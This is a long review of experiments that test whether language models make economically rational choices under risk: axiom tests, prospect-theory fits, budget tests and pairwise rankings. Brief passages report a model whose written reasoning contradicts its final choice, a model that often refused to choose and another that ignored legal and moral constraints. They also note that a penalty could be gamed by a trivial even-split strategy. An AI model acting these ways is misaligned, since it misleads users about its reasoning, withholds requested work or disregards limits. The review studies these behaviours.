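Continuity means that any outcome, however bad, is acceptable if its probability is small enough. Suppose someone prefers \$30 to \$20 and \$20 to \$10. Continuity requires that, for some probability $p$, they are indifferent between \$20 for certain and a gamble that pays \$30 with probability $p$ and \$10 otherwise. If they care only about expected value, $p$ is 50%. If their utility is the square root of the payoff, $p$ is about 57%. Someone who refuses any risk of ending up with \$10, and so would turn down the gamble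 even if $p$ were 99.9999%, violates continuity.

Independence means that mixing the same extra possibility into two gambles should not reverse the preference between them. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexamples, and *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) discusses one with payoffs of 3,000 and 4,000. Many people prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. Now mix each option with a 75% chance of getting nothing. The choice becomes a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, and many of the same people switch to the 4,000. No utility function allows this. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies

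$$U(3000) > 0.8\,U(4000)$$

and multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

$$0.25\,U(3000) > 0.2\,U(4000)$$

so the 25% chance of 3,000 should win as well.

Tak and colleagues wrote questions for all four axioms. The models could answer A, B or "Indifferent". They always chose their most probable next token, so sampling added no randomness between repeated runs, even when the options had uncertain outcomes.

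To test completeness, they asked each question with the options in both orders and counted a changed choice as a violation. For transitivity, they scored triples of options, a test on which random choices average 75%. For continuity, they offered a choice between a sure \$20 and a gamble that paid either \$30 or \$10, and raised the chance of \$30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A model passed if it switched from the sure sum to the gamble only once. A sample question for independence offered a choice between a 67% chance of \$30 and a 67% chance of \$20, with \$10 otherwise in both cases.

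Models that reasoned first complied with the axioms more often, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues infer that models which answer without reasoning are not fit for economic settings. Failing these questions supports that view because some of them are very easy, but passing is much weaker evidence of rational preferences. The continuity and independence questions included an instruction to maximise money, so they measured arithmetic and instruction-following more than preference. The sample independence question offers \$30 or \$20 at the same odds, which gives a chooser no reason to make Allais's reversal. Even the person who refuses any risk of ending up with \$10 would pass the continuity test, because they would take \$20 at every step up to 95% and switch once, at 100%.

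One violation of expected value remained when the models reasoned. Most models almost always chose to bet on drawing red from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls rather than from an urn of 50 balls with an unknown mix. The two bets are equally good if red is as likely as black in the unknown urn. People also tend to prefer known odds, but less strongly. Tak and colleagues noticed that the Olmo Instruct model, which seemed to have no preference, was mostly following the order of the options.

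### What emotional steering changed

Tak and colleagues then tried to shift the models' choices with emotion. They used two methods. One was to tell the model in the prompt to act as a person feeling fear, anger, joy or sadness. The other was to change the numbers inside the network while it worked. At each token, they took the model's internal state $h$ at certain layers and added a direction $v$ associated with the emotion,

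$$\tilde h = h + \beta\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength.

With fear in the prompt, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled, however good the gamble was. With anger in the prompt, it gambled more, even when the gamble was worth less than the sure sum. Changing the model's internal state instead shifted its choices more gradually, and it still gambled more often as the gamble improved, but the effects were smaller and less reliable.

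Both methods lowered the scores on the axiom tests only slightly. A model that never gambles can have perfectly coherent preferences, so these tests are poor at detecting when a sentence about fear has changed the model's attitude to risk. Anyone who relies on a model's caution would have to test it with the prompts they use.

A model's written reasoning does not always match its choice. In one example with no steering, Qwen3-8B had to choose between \$20 and \$30. It reasoned at length that it could not receive money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then chose the \$30.

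### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose. It changes expected utility in two ways. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and they treat probabilities as if they were larger or smaller than they are. A common version of the value function is

$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{a} & x\ge 0\\ -\lambda(-x)^{a} & x<0\end{cases}$$

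If $a$ is below 1, each extra dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. The number $\lambda$ measures loss aversion, and a value above 1 means a loss counts for more than an equal gain. With the standard human estimates, $a=0.88$ and $\lambda=2.25$, someone would risk losing \$100 on a coin flip only if they could win at least about \$250.

A common formula for the weight that people give to a probability $p$ is

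$$w(p)=e^{-(-\ln p)^{\alpha}}$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, the weight equals the probability. If $\alpha$ is 0.69, a 1% chance counts as nearly 6% and a 90% chance as 81%. Overweighting small chances helps explain why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

With these human figures, prospect theory implies that someone offered Ge and colleagues' second pair will take the sure \$3,500, but will gamble when the payoffs are losses. The second chooser in the frame-consistency table follows this pattern and gets a perfect score, which may be why people looked surprisingly consistent on that measure.

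Ge and colleagues fitted a version of the theory to their data, with a different weighting formula and the softmax rule for choice, which let them estimate how sensitive each chooser was to differences in value. When the questions stated the odds, the fitted value exponents were between 0.79 and 0.93 for all seven commercial models and 0.87 for people. Sensitivity differed far more. For gains, it was 27 to 221 in the conversational models and 815 to 1,000, the highest value allowed, in the reasoning models. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that the conversational models had much the same attitude to risk as the reasoning models but made noisier choices.

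Three pairs of gambles are too few to support that reading. If a chooser does not distort probabilities, any exponent from about 0.73 to 1.24 leads to the same choices on all three pairs as maximising expected value. Choices on these pairs therefore cannot be used to distinguish a cautious chooser at the bottom of that range, who would accept \$39 in place of a coin toss for \$100, from one at the top who enjoys risk and would hold out for \$57. The same problem appears in the fit for GPT-5.1, where the exponent is 0.87, which means caution, but Ge and colleagues report a 95% interval of 1.28 to 1.35, which means a taste for risk. For people, a slightly different version of the formula changes the exponent from 0.87 to 0.04. Ge and colleagues advise against treating the fitted numbers as precise.

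The division into two groups is much better supported, but only for these gambles. Ge and colleagues tested it by simulating new answers to the same questions, which rules out luck in the ten runs as the explanation. The test cannot show whether the division would hold for gambles with other payoffs, more than two outcomes, or a one-in-a-million chance of disaster.

### Human-like caution or risk neutrality

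Researchers disagree about whether models share human attitudes to risk. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, found that three models of the time were averse to risk and loss, as people tend to be. They asked each model about three lists of gambles 300 times and fitted the same three numbers to its choices.

| Chooser | Value exponent $a$ | Probability weighting $\alpha$ | Loss aversion $\lambda$ |
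|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.40 | 1.18 | 1.48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.69 | 0.76 | 6.32 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.50 | 0.88 | 2.33 |
| People | 0.52 | 0.69 | 3.47 |

The format of the questions may have produced much of this caution. In each list, option A was the safer choice and option B improved from row to row. The model had to give the number of the last row in which it would take A, without explaining. The first two lists had 14 rows, and the answer had to be from 1 to 13. In the second and third lists, an expected-value maximiser would answer 1, the lowest number allowed, so any mistake would look like caution. A program that answered 7 to both of the first two lists without reading them would get an estimated exponent of about 0.65 and a weighting of about 0.7, close to the values for Claude 3 Opus and not far from those for people. The format also hides inconsistency, because a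 single number can't show whether a model would switch back and forth between A and B.

Later studies with separate choices mostly found weaker biases. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Qwen model's choices fit an exponent of 1.06 for gains, almost no distortion of the odds of winning, and a loss aversion of 1.54. Across the nine models in Marks and Vollberg's experiment, loss aversion ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. Prospect theory still fitted eight of the nine best, but this does not make them human-like, because the theory's extra parameters can also capture small departures from expected value, such as the habit of taking the sure sum when two options tie.

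Marks and Vollberg also found that how a question is asked can create or remove a human-like pattern. They had models rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various sums. When a model rated each sum in a separate prompt, it rated small sums almost as extremely as large ones, which exaggerated the curve found in humans. When two of the models rated all the sums together, the ratings became nearly proportional to the money. A choice between gambles also presents sums side by side, which may be why choices follow expected value more closely than isolated ratings do.

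Large effects can reappear when the choice is set in a story. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Kenneth Payne gave five models three options with the same expected value: half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point or a 25% chance of two. He set the choice in sport, business, careers and international crises, and described it sometimes as a chance to gain and sometimes as a threat of loss. Each model answered each version 25 times.

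| Story | Safe option when gaining | Safe option when losing |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |

Prospect theory predicts that people take more risks when facing losses than when facing gains. The models did this in the game and the border dispute, but they took fewer risks when facing losses in the career story and hardly changed in the merger. Models that reasoned before choosing showed no consistent advantage.

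The stories change the situation along with the description, so they do not isolate framing. In the gain version of the game story, the teams are tied with two minutes left, so a sure lead could win the title. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind and playing safe is hopeless. A coach who takes more risks when far behind is not making an error. The career story also changes from a growing field to one with widespread layoffs, where a guaranteed job is more attractive.

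Payne's results are also compatible with the models being nearly risk neutral. All three options had the same expected value, so a model could maximise expected value and still pick any of them. Calculating expected value doesn't help with such a choice, which may be why the reasoning models did no better. When Payne replaced the stories with symbols, GPT-4o and o3 nearly always answered that the options were equal. The experiment shows that a story can affect which of several equally valuable options a model picks, but it doesn't show how much expected value a model would give up because of a story.

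### Models released in the second half of 2026

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, measured how much expected value a model would give up to avoid risk. They offered it a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (points in a game) and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. They presented each of the 11 sure amounts 50 times at temperature 1 and estimated the certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which the model is indifferent between the two options.

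OpenAI's full-size models moved steadily towards risk neutrality, with certainty equivalents of 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues treat 9.49 as perfectly neutral, although the gamble is worth 10 on average. One would expect this value from a model that gambles when the sure amount is 9 and takes the sure amount when it is 10, again breaking the tie in favour of safety. They ran these models without a separate reasoning stage, so a recent model can be risk-neutral on a simple gamble without one. The smaller models moved less steadily, but every GPT-5.6 model was within half a token of neutrality.

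They then tested whether four newer models, with reasoning at its default setting, were sensitive to details that should not matter. The table shows how much the certainty equivalent varied, in tokens, so lower numbers mean more stable choices. The first row is a standard deviation, and the others are the largest differences between versions.

| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
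|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Wording of the question | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| An extra, irrelevant sentence | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of the options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure amounts shown together or separately | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Format of the answer | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

Three of the models were almost perfectly stable. The two rows on wording and extra sentences exclude the 20% of versions that caused the most variation, so the zeros there may overstate these models' stability. Claude Opus 5 was the least stable, though one sentence in the paper calls it the most stable. Swapping the order of the options moved its certainty equivalent by nearly one token, which affects its choice only when the sure amount is already close to the point of indifference.

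Mikaelson and colleagues argue that newer models are more stable because they are more likely to calculate expected value and follow it. The calculation gives the same result regardless of order or wording, but it can leave out things that should count. In more realistic scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol largely ignored the stakes, including legal and moral constraints, and treated each case as an arithmetic problem. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and responded more to the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose.

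A risk-neutral model would always advise Bernoulli's pauper to buy the lottery ticket. These experiments used only even odds, so they provide little evidence about how the newest models treat a small chance of a very large loss. Mikaelson and colleagues add that choices between lotteries may not predict how a model behaves when it acts on its own.

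## Budget tests of whether choices fit one set of preferences

When a model chooses between two gambles, its answer shows only which of the two it preferred. Each answer in a budget test shows more, because the model divides a fixed sum between two goods at stated prices, and choosing one division means rejecting every other division it could have afforded.

In the version that tests attitudes to risk, the goods are two assets, A and B. Each unit of A pays \$1 only if a fair coin lands heads, and each unit of B pays \$1 only if it lands tails. A model that buys 20 units of A and 40 of B has an even chance of \$20 or \$40. The researcher changes the prices and asks again, often for 25 rounds. Buying equal amounts of both assets removes all the risk, and spending everything on the cheaper one gives the highest expected value. A sensible chooser could pick either of these or anything in between,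 so the researcher looks for answers from different rounds that contradict each other.

### Revealed preference and the efficiency index

Economists call a preference "revealed" when they infer it from what someone buys. Suppose asset A costs \$1 and asset B costs \$2, and a model spends \$100 on 20 A and 40 B. It could have bought 40 A and 20 B for \$80 and spent the other \$20 on more of both, so it has revealed a strict preference for the bundle it bought. In the next round A costs \$2 and B costs \$1, and the model reveals the opposite preference by spending \$100 on 40 A and 20 B when 20 A and 40 B would have cost \$80. Because the coin is fair, the two bundles are the same gamble, so in each round the model paid \$100 for something it could have had for \$80.

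The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) forbids such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of several choices. Let $p_t$ be the prices in round $t$ and $x_t$ the bundle bought. The purchase reveals that $x_t$ is at least as good as another bundle $x_s$ if

$$p_t\cdot x_s \le p_t\cdot x_t$$

and strictly better if $x_s$ would have cost less. GARP requires that if a chain of these preferences leads from $x_t$ to $x_s$, no purchase reveals $x_s$ to be strictly better than $x_t$.

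The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function explains them all, meaning that each chosen bundle has the highest utility of any the budget allowed. This function assigns utility to whole bundles and need not be an expected utility.

Most people slip somewhere in 25 rounds, so researchers also measure how badly a chooser fails. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index counts a preference only if the rejected bundle would have cost at most a fraction $e$ of what the chooser spent:

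$$p_t\cdot x_s \le e\,(p_t\cdot x_t)$$

The index is the largest $e$ that leaves no contradiction. In the example, each rejected bundle cost 80% of the budget. Both preferences still count and contradict each other at $e=0.85$, but neither is strict at $e=0.8$, so the index is 0.8. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) compares imperfect efficiency to a consumer throwing away part of the budget, which here would be 20%.

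The score depends on the worst contradiction, not on how many there are. A model that made the two choices above and 23 consistent ones would score 0.8, and a model that contradicted itself this way all the time could get the same score.

Variation between a model's answers lowers the index only when the answers contradict choices at other prices. If a model gets the same budget twice and divides it differently, the two bundles count as equally good under GARP, because each used up the whole budget.

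### GPT-3.5 and the random chooser

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two options. It did this in four settings: two risky assets, money today or in a month, money for itself or a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. Only the first setting had uncertain outcomes. The researchers ran each setting 100 times at temperature 0 and gave the same tasks to people in the United States.

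GPT-3.5's average index was between 0.997 and 0.999 in all four settings, while people's averages ranged from 0.963 to 0.985. In each setting, between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs contained no violation.

The economist Stephen Bronars proposed comparing budget test results with those of simulated choosers that pick a random point on every budget line. With only the two budgets in the example, such a chooser would violate GARP one time in nine, and its average index would be 0.98. Longer tests are much harder to pass by luck, because 25 rounds contain 300 pairs of choices that might conflict. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, 99.9% of random choosers violated GARP, so GPT-3.5 was clearly not choosing at random.

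GPT-3.5's consistency depended on how the prompt presented the prices. In the main test, the prompt gave the number of units that one point would buy. When it instead gave the number of points that one unit would cost, the average index fell to 0.901 for risk, 0.884 for time, 0.698 for money shared with a stranger and 0.894 for food. This is a framing effect in the strict sense, because the budgets were the same. When GPT-3.5 had to pick from a list of 11 ways to divide the budget, its averages fell to between 0.780 and 0.908. A list can make a consistent chooser look inconsistent if it omits the division they want, but people's scores fell less than GPT-3.5's in both variations.

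Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may have relied on familiar phrases in unfamiliar tasks, such as "50-50 split" for the new price format and "all or nothing" for the list. But a model that always split its points evenly, or always put them all on the first asset, would score a perfect 1. Such habits could lower the index only if the model followed them in some rounds and not others.

### Later models and assigned roles

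Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four newer models. They ran every version 100 times at each model's default temperature, which allowed its answers to vary. The table gives the average index for risk.

| Model | One round at a time | All 25 rounds in one prompt | Choice from 21 listed divisions |
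|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |

The two small models still had GPT-3.5's trouble with lists, but the two large ones did not. Even when the rounds came one at a time, each prompt included the earlier rounds and the model's answers to them. A model could therefore keep its choices consistent by copying its earlier answers. Putting each round in a separate conversation would be a stricter test.

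Researchers disagree about whether telling a model to play a professional role makes it less consistent. In *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, Wen (2025) told OpenAI's o1-mini to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist. Wen reports average indexes of 0.127 for the biotechnology expert and 0.298 for the economist, compared with 0.916 for an agent without a profession, and concludes that specialization conflicts with economic rationality.

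These figures are hard to believe. With mirrored prices like those in the example, two choices can produce an index of 0.127 only if one asset costs about eight times as much as the other and the model spends nearly everything on the expensive one both times. It would be strange for an economist to invest this way, and an error in recording the quantities could produce the same score. The agent without a profession also had 99 violations, more than the biotechnology expert's 88. Wen reports an index of 0.873 for GPT-3.5 and attributes it to Chen and colleagues, whose own averages were all at least 0.997.

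Wang and colleagues tested 14 personas, including several occupations, on all four of their models, and no persona significantly changed any model's index. Personas did often change the same models' choices in other economic games, such as how much money to share. A role can thus change a model's preferences without making its choices contradict each other. The better evidence indicates that roles do little harm to consistency on budget tests.

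The same method works for choices that don't involve money. Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, asked 39 models five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 161 rounds, the model picked one set of answers from a list of 100, with no uncertainty about outcomes. The list changed between rounds as a buyer's options would when prices change. Seror compared each model's index with those of random choosers facing the same lists. Only seven models scored above 95% of the random choosers, and about two would be expected to do so by chance. The other 32 models may have had no stable moral preferences, or the lists may have left out the answers they would otherwise have chosen.

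### Simple rules with perfect scores

Several rules pass the two-asset test perfectly although they involve very little thought.

| Rule | Preferences it fits | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Spend half the money on each asset | Moderate caution | 1 |
| Buy equal amounts of both | Extreme caution | 1 |
| Spend everything on the cheaper asset | Indifference to risk | 1 |
| Spend everything on the first asset | Interest only in heads | 1 |

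The model in Chen and colleagues' study divided points between two assets, so a program that answered "50 and 50" in every round without reading the prices would get a perfect score. Its choices would also fit expected utility theory, because someone whose utility is the logarithm of the payoff should spend half on each asset.

Chen and colleagues knew that clustered answers might produce high scores, so they checked whether GPT-3.5 bought less of a good as its relative price rose. They used a rank correlation, on which −1 means the relative amount always falls when the relative price rises. GPT-3.5 averaged between −0.951 and −0.992, closer to −1 than people did. But this check cannot rule out an even split of the points, which scores exactly −1 because 50 points buy fewer units when the price is higher.

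The preferences that they estimated are more informative. In all four settings, the function they fitted ranks bundles in the same way as

$$U=\alpha x_1^{\rho}+(1-\alpha)x_2^{\rho}$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the first good (the better outcome, in the risk setting), and a higher $\rho$ means a greater willingness to concentrate on the better buy. An even split would give an $\alpha$ of 0.5 and a $\rho$ of about 0.

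| Setting | $\alpha$, GPT-3.5 | $\alpha$, people | $\rho$, GPT-3.5 | $\rho$, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.488 | 0.335 |
| Today or in a month | 0.504 | 0.513 | 0.466 | 0.981 |
| Oneself or a stranger | 0.512 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.330 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.501 | 0.583 | 0.491 | 0.386 |

Both of GPT-3.5's estimates were close to 0.5 in every setting. Its $\rho$ value shows that it was not simply splitting its points evenly, but dividing them in proportion to what each point buys would give estimates of 0.5. If a point buys two units of A or one of B, this rule puts 67 points on A and 33 on B. The rule requires no view about risk, patience, generosity or food. Because the estimates are pooled, they don't prove that GPT-3.5 followed the rule in every run, but they make it doubtful that the high scores reflected four separate sets of preferences.

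A high index also does not show that preferences are stable between runs, because researchers calculate it separately for each run. When Chen and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1, the average index hardly changed, but the estimates of $\rho$ varied more from run to run. Each run could be internally consistent but reflect a different attitude to risk.

Tests with two goods are also easier to pass than tests with more. With two goods, if a longer chain of choices is contradictory, some pair of choices must also contradict each other directly, so transitivity adds no further requirement. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, analyse an experiment in which people divided a budget among three assets 50 times. Only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP, and the average index was 0.870.

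Researchers can make the test stricter by using the known odds. Suppose the first asset costs \$2 and the second \$1. The program that always buys the first gets an even chance of \$50 or nothing, when the same money would buy an even chance of \$100 or nothing. Nobody who prefers more money to less should choose this way, but GARP allows it because the program's choices never contradict each other. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes versions of the efficiency index that also require choosers to avoid gambles that are worse in this way, or to maximise expected utility. At these prices, the first version would give the program at most 0.5, because \$50 spent on the second asset buys an equally good gamble.

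Even a model that passes the strictest test may have the wrong preferences for the person it advises. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024, revised 2026) had GPT-5, Gemini and Claude recommend to simulated customers how to divide money between two assets. Each customer had a known level of risk aversion and gave extra weight to either the worse or the better outcome. The models saw up to 125 of a customer's past choices. Without seeing any past choices, GPT-5 recommended whatever had the highest expected return, which is perfectly consistent advice but bad for a cautious customer.

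For most types of customer, GPT-5's recommendations were hardly better after 125 past choices than after five. It learned how risk-averse some customers were but mostly failed to learn how much weight they gave to bad outcomes. Claude learned both for a much wider range of customers. Three standard machine-learning methods also kept improving with more data, so the past choices contained the information that GPT-5 missed.

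### Evaluation without labels

Most tests of language models need someone to supply the right answers. Andrews argues that theorems like Afriat's make it possible to evaluate a model without them. A researcher can generate thousands of budget problems, collect the model's choices and check whether they are consistent with each other.

The theorem is an "if and only if" statement, so a GARP violation proves that no utility function fits the choices. More importantly, if the choices satisfy GARP, some utility function fits them, and no further test of the same choices could show that they are inconsistent with utility maximization. Separate checks, such as one for transitivity and one for order effects, cannot guarantee this, because a model might pass them all and fail one that nobody thought of. The guarantee covers only the choices collected, and more rounds or more goods could still expose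 a contradiction.

Andrews proposes using 1 minus the efficiency index as a penalty, either to compare models or to train them. Researchers could describe the same problem in several ways and pool the answers, so that contradictions between wordings would also count toward the penalty. This would catch a model that chose consistently within each of Chen and colleagues' price formats but followed a different rule in each.

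The index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a rejected bundle would have cost exactly the whole budget. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids this problem, provided the model always spends its whole budget and each choice depends only on that round's prices and budget. Tests that show a model its earlier answers don't meet the second condition.

Aguiar and Kashaev object that the penalty might disrupt training in unexpected ways, that someone has to choose its weight, and that scores on the index depend heavily on the design of the test. A simpler danger is that a model trained only to reduce the penalty could bring it to zero by always splitting its money evenly. Andrews proposes using the penalty only alongside other training signals.

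### Testing beliefs and preferences together

GARP doesn't test whether a model has stable beliefs about which outcome is likelier. Suppose a model doesn't know the odds of heads and tails. When A costs \$2 and B costs \$1, it buys 40 A and 20 B. When both cost \$1, it buys 40 A and 60 B. The second bundle would have cost \$140 at the first prices, more than the \$100 the model spent, so the choices don't contradict each other and the efficiency index is 1.

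These choices do require conflicting beliefs if the model is averse or indifferent to risk. In the first round, it bought more of A than of B even though A cost twice as much. That is consistent only with a belief that heads is at least twice as likely as tails, since otherwise moving some money to B would be better. In the second round, it bought more of B when both cost the same, which is consistent only with a belief that tails is at least as likely as heads.

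The economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a condition in 2015 that rules out all such conflicts. For two rounds like these, where the chooser holds more A in round 1 and more B in round 2, it requires that

$$\frac{p_1(A)}{p_1(B)}\times\frac{p_2(B)}{p_2(A)}\le 1$$

In the example, the product is 2 × 1 = 2, so the choices fail. The full condition extends this to comparisons across any number of rounds and outcomes. In each comparison, the chooser holds more of one asset than of another. Every round and every outcome must appear equally often on the larger and smaller sides, so that beliefs and the value of money cancel out, leaving only the prices. Echenique and Saito proved that choices meet the condition if and only if one set of probabilities and one utility function without a taste for risk explain them all.

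The test allows any probabilities that fit the choices, including absurd ones. A program that spends everything on the first asset passes, because its choices fit a firm belief that the coin will land heads. If the prompt said that the coin was fair, a researcher would catch the error only by testing the choices against a probability of 50%.

The condition may also be too strict. It rules out a preference for known odds over unknown ones, which some people consider sensible and most of the models in Tak and colleagues' urn experiment showed. It also rules out valuing money more in some circumstances than in others, as people might if they expect large bills when they fall ill. Echenique and Saito have a second version that allows this. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no study that had applied either version to a language model's choices.

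## Repeated pairwise choices and the search for a single ranking

Researchers ask a model to choose between two options, such as receiving a kayak or having scientists discover a new species in the Amazon, and repeat this with many other pairs. Budget tests cannot measure preferences like this one because they only work for goods that come in amounts and have prices. If the model has stable preferences, a single ranking of the options should account for most of its answers. In most of these studies, the outcomes are certain and only the model's answers vary. The exceptions are a set of lotteries and a study of Llama models, both covered below.

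### How pairwise choices become a ranking

The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option $i$ a score $\theta_i$. The probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is then

$$P(i\text{ over }j)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

This is the softmax formula for two options at temperature 1, and it implies that odds multiply. Suppose a language model picks A over B in 15 of 20 runs and B over C in 12 of 20. The odds are 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so the odds of A over C should be 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of 82%. If the model picks A over C in 16 or 17 of 20 runs, three scores, one for each option, describe all its choices well.

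Researchers can fit scores to any set of choices, even ones that form a cycle. If the same model picks C over A in 14 of 20 runs, the best-fitting scores rank C first, A second and B last. But those scores imply a 57% chance of picking A over B, while the observed rate is 75%. Being able to produce a ranking is therefore not evidence that a model has coherent preferences. Researchers check the ranking by fitting scores to some of the pairs and testing how well those scores predict the choices on the rest, a method called held-out prediction.

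A variant named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone draws each option's value from a normal distribution with its own mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Unlike Bradley-Terry, this version lets some options be noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have means of 1, 0 and −0.5, and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 5. The ranking by mean is A, B, C, but the model picks A over B almost every time and A over C only 62% of the time.

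### Coherence and scale in *Utility Engineering*

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted the Thurstonian version to the choices of 23 models. The options were 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, usually ten times at temperature 1. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of them. After each round, they refitted the scores and chose new pairs of outcomes that had close mean scores and had appeared in few comparisons.

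More capable models were more decisive and had fewer cycles. In the largest models, the chance of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1%, compared with 25% when choices are made by coin toss. The fitted scores also predicted held-out choices more accurately as models improved. Mazeika and colleagues describe this as coherence emerging with scale, but they plotted many of their results against scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Those results show that coherence rises with exam performance, but they do not isolate the effect of model size.

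The accuracy figure can also be high when the predicted probabilities are far off. A prediction counts as correct if the option with the higher score is the one the model usually chose, so a prediction of 55% counts as correct even if the model chose that option 95% of the time.

Fitted scores let researchers infer trade-offs that they never put to a model directly. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form $U=a\ln N+b$ to the utility of $N$ lives, then found the numbers of lives in different countries that had equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Small changes in the fitted values can change such ratios a lot. If two countries have the same $a$, the ratio is $e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$, so when $a$ is 0.3, reducing the gap between the $b$ values from 0.69 to 0.48 reduces the ratio from 10 to 5.

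Even the strongest models sometimes chose by position. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference when the prompt allows no ties. In their example, GPT-4o always chose a car over \$1,000 and always chose \$10,000 over the car, but with \$3,000 it answered "A" in both orders. They averaged over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split, and found that the scores then fitted much better.

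The example shows that an order effect can coexist with a real preference, but it does not establish that the model is indifferent in the close cases. A model with a small fixed bias towards "A" would behave the same way, because the bias would decide only those cases. The fit would also improve whatever caused the order effect, since a ranking of outcomes cannot represent an effect of position. Someone who asks GPT-4o once about the car and the \$3,000 will get an answer that depends on the order of the options.

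In one experiment, Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries, such as a 50% chance of \$100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and events with unstated odds, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election. They fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the lottery's expected utility. On average, the two were closer in more capable models.

This test is partly stricter than expected utility theory requires. The spacing of the fitted scores comes from how often a model picks one outcome over another, and the theory does not require this spacing to match how the model trades off risks, so a mismatch would not prove a violation. But the error can also be small simply because two prizes have similar utilities, since any value between them will be close to the average. A later section covers whether models act on these fitted preferences.

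### Ten Llama models and Tversky's gambles

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested transitivity without fitting scores. The models chose between gambles, so the outcomes were uncertain, and the researchers changed the random seed between runs, so the answers could vary too.

The gambles came in five sets of five. Amos Tversky designed three of the sets in 1969 to lead people into cycles. In one, the gambles run in equal steps from a 7/24 chance of \$5.00 to an 11/24 chance of \$4.00. Neighbouring gambles have such similar odds that people may choose the larger prize, but when comparing the first gamble with the last, they may choose the better odds.

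Ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 chose between every pair in both orders, with ten seeds and six ways of writing the odds and prizes. This made 60,000 choices. Song and colleagues tested two conditions. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if a model picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, it also picks A over C at least half the time. The other condition is that the choices could come from drawing a transitive ranking at random each time. For five options, this means that every three must satisfy

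$$P_{AB}+P_{BC}-P_{AC}\le 1$$

Neither condition implies the other. If a model always picks A over B and B over C but picks A over C only half the time, it passes the weak condition and fails the mixture condition. If it picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 40% of the time, it fails the weak condition and passes the mixture condition.

Song and colleagues compared each condition with an unrestricted model that allows any choice probabilities. Only 11 of the 600 comparisons gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten of them against the mixture condition. All 11 came from versions trained to chat or follow instructions rather than from base models, which are trained only to predict text. Seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

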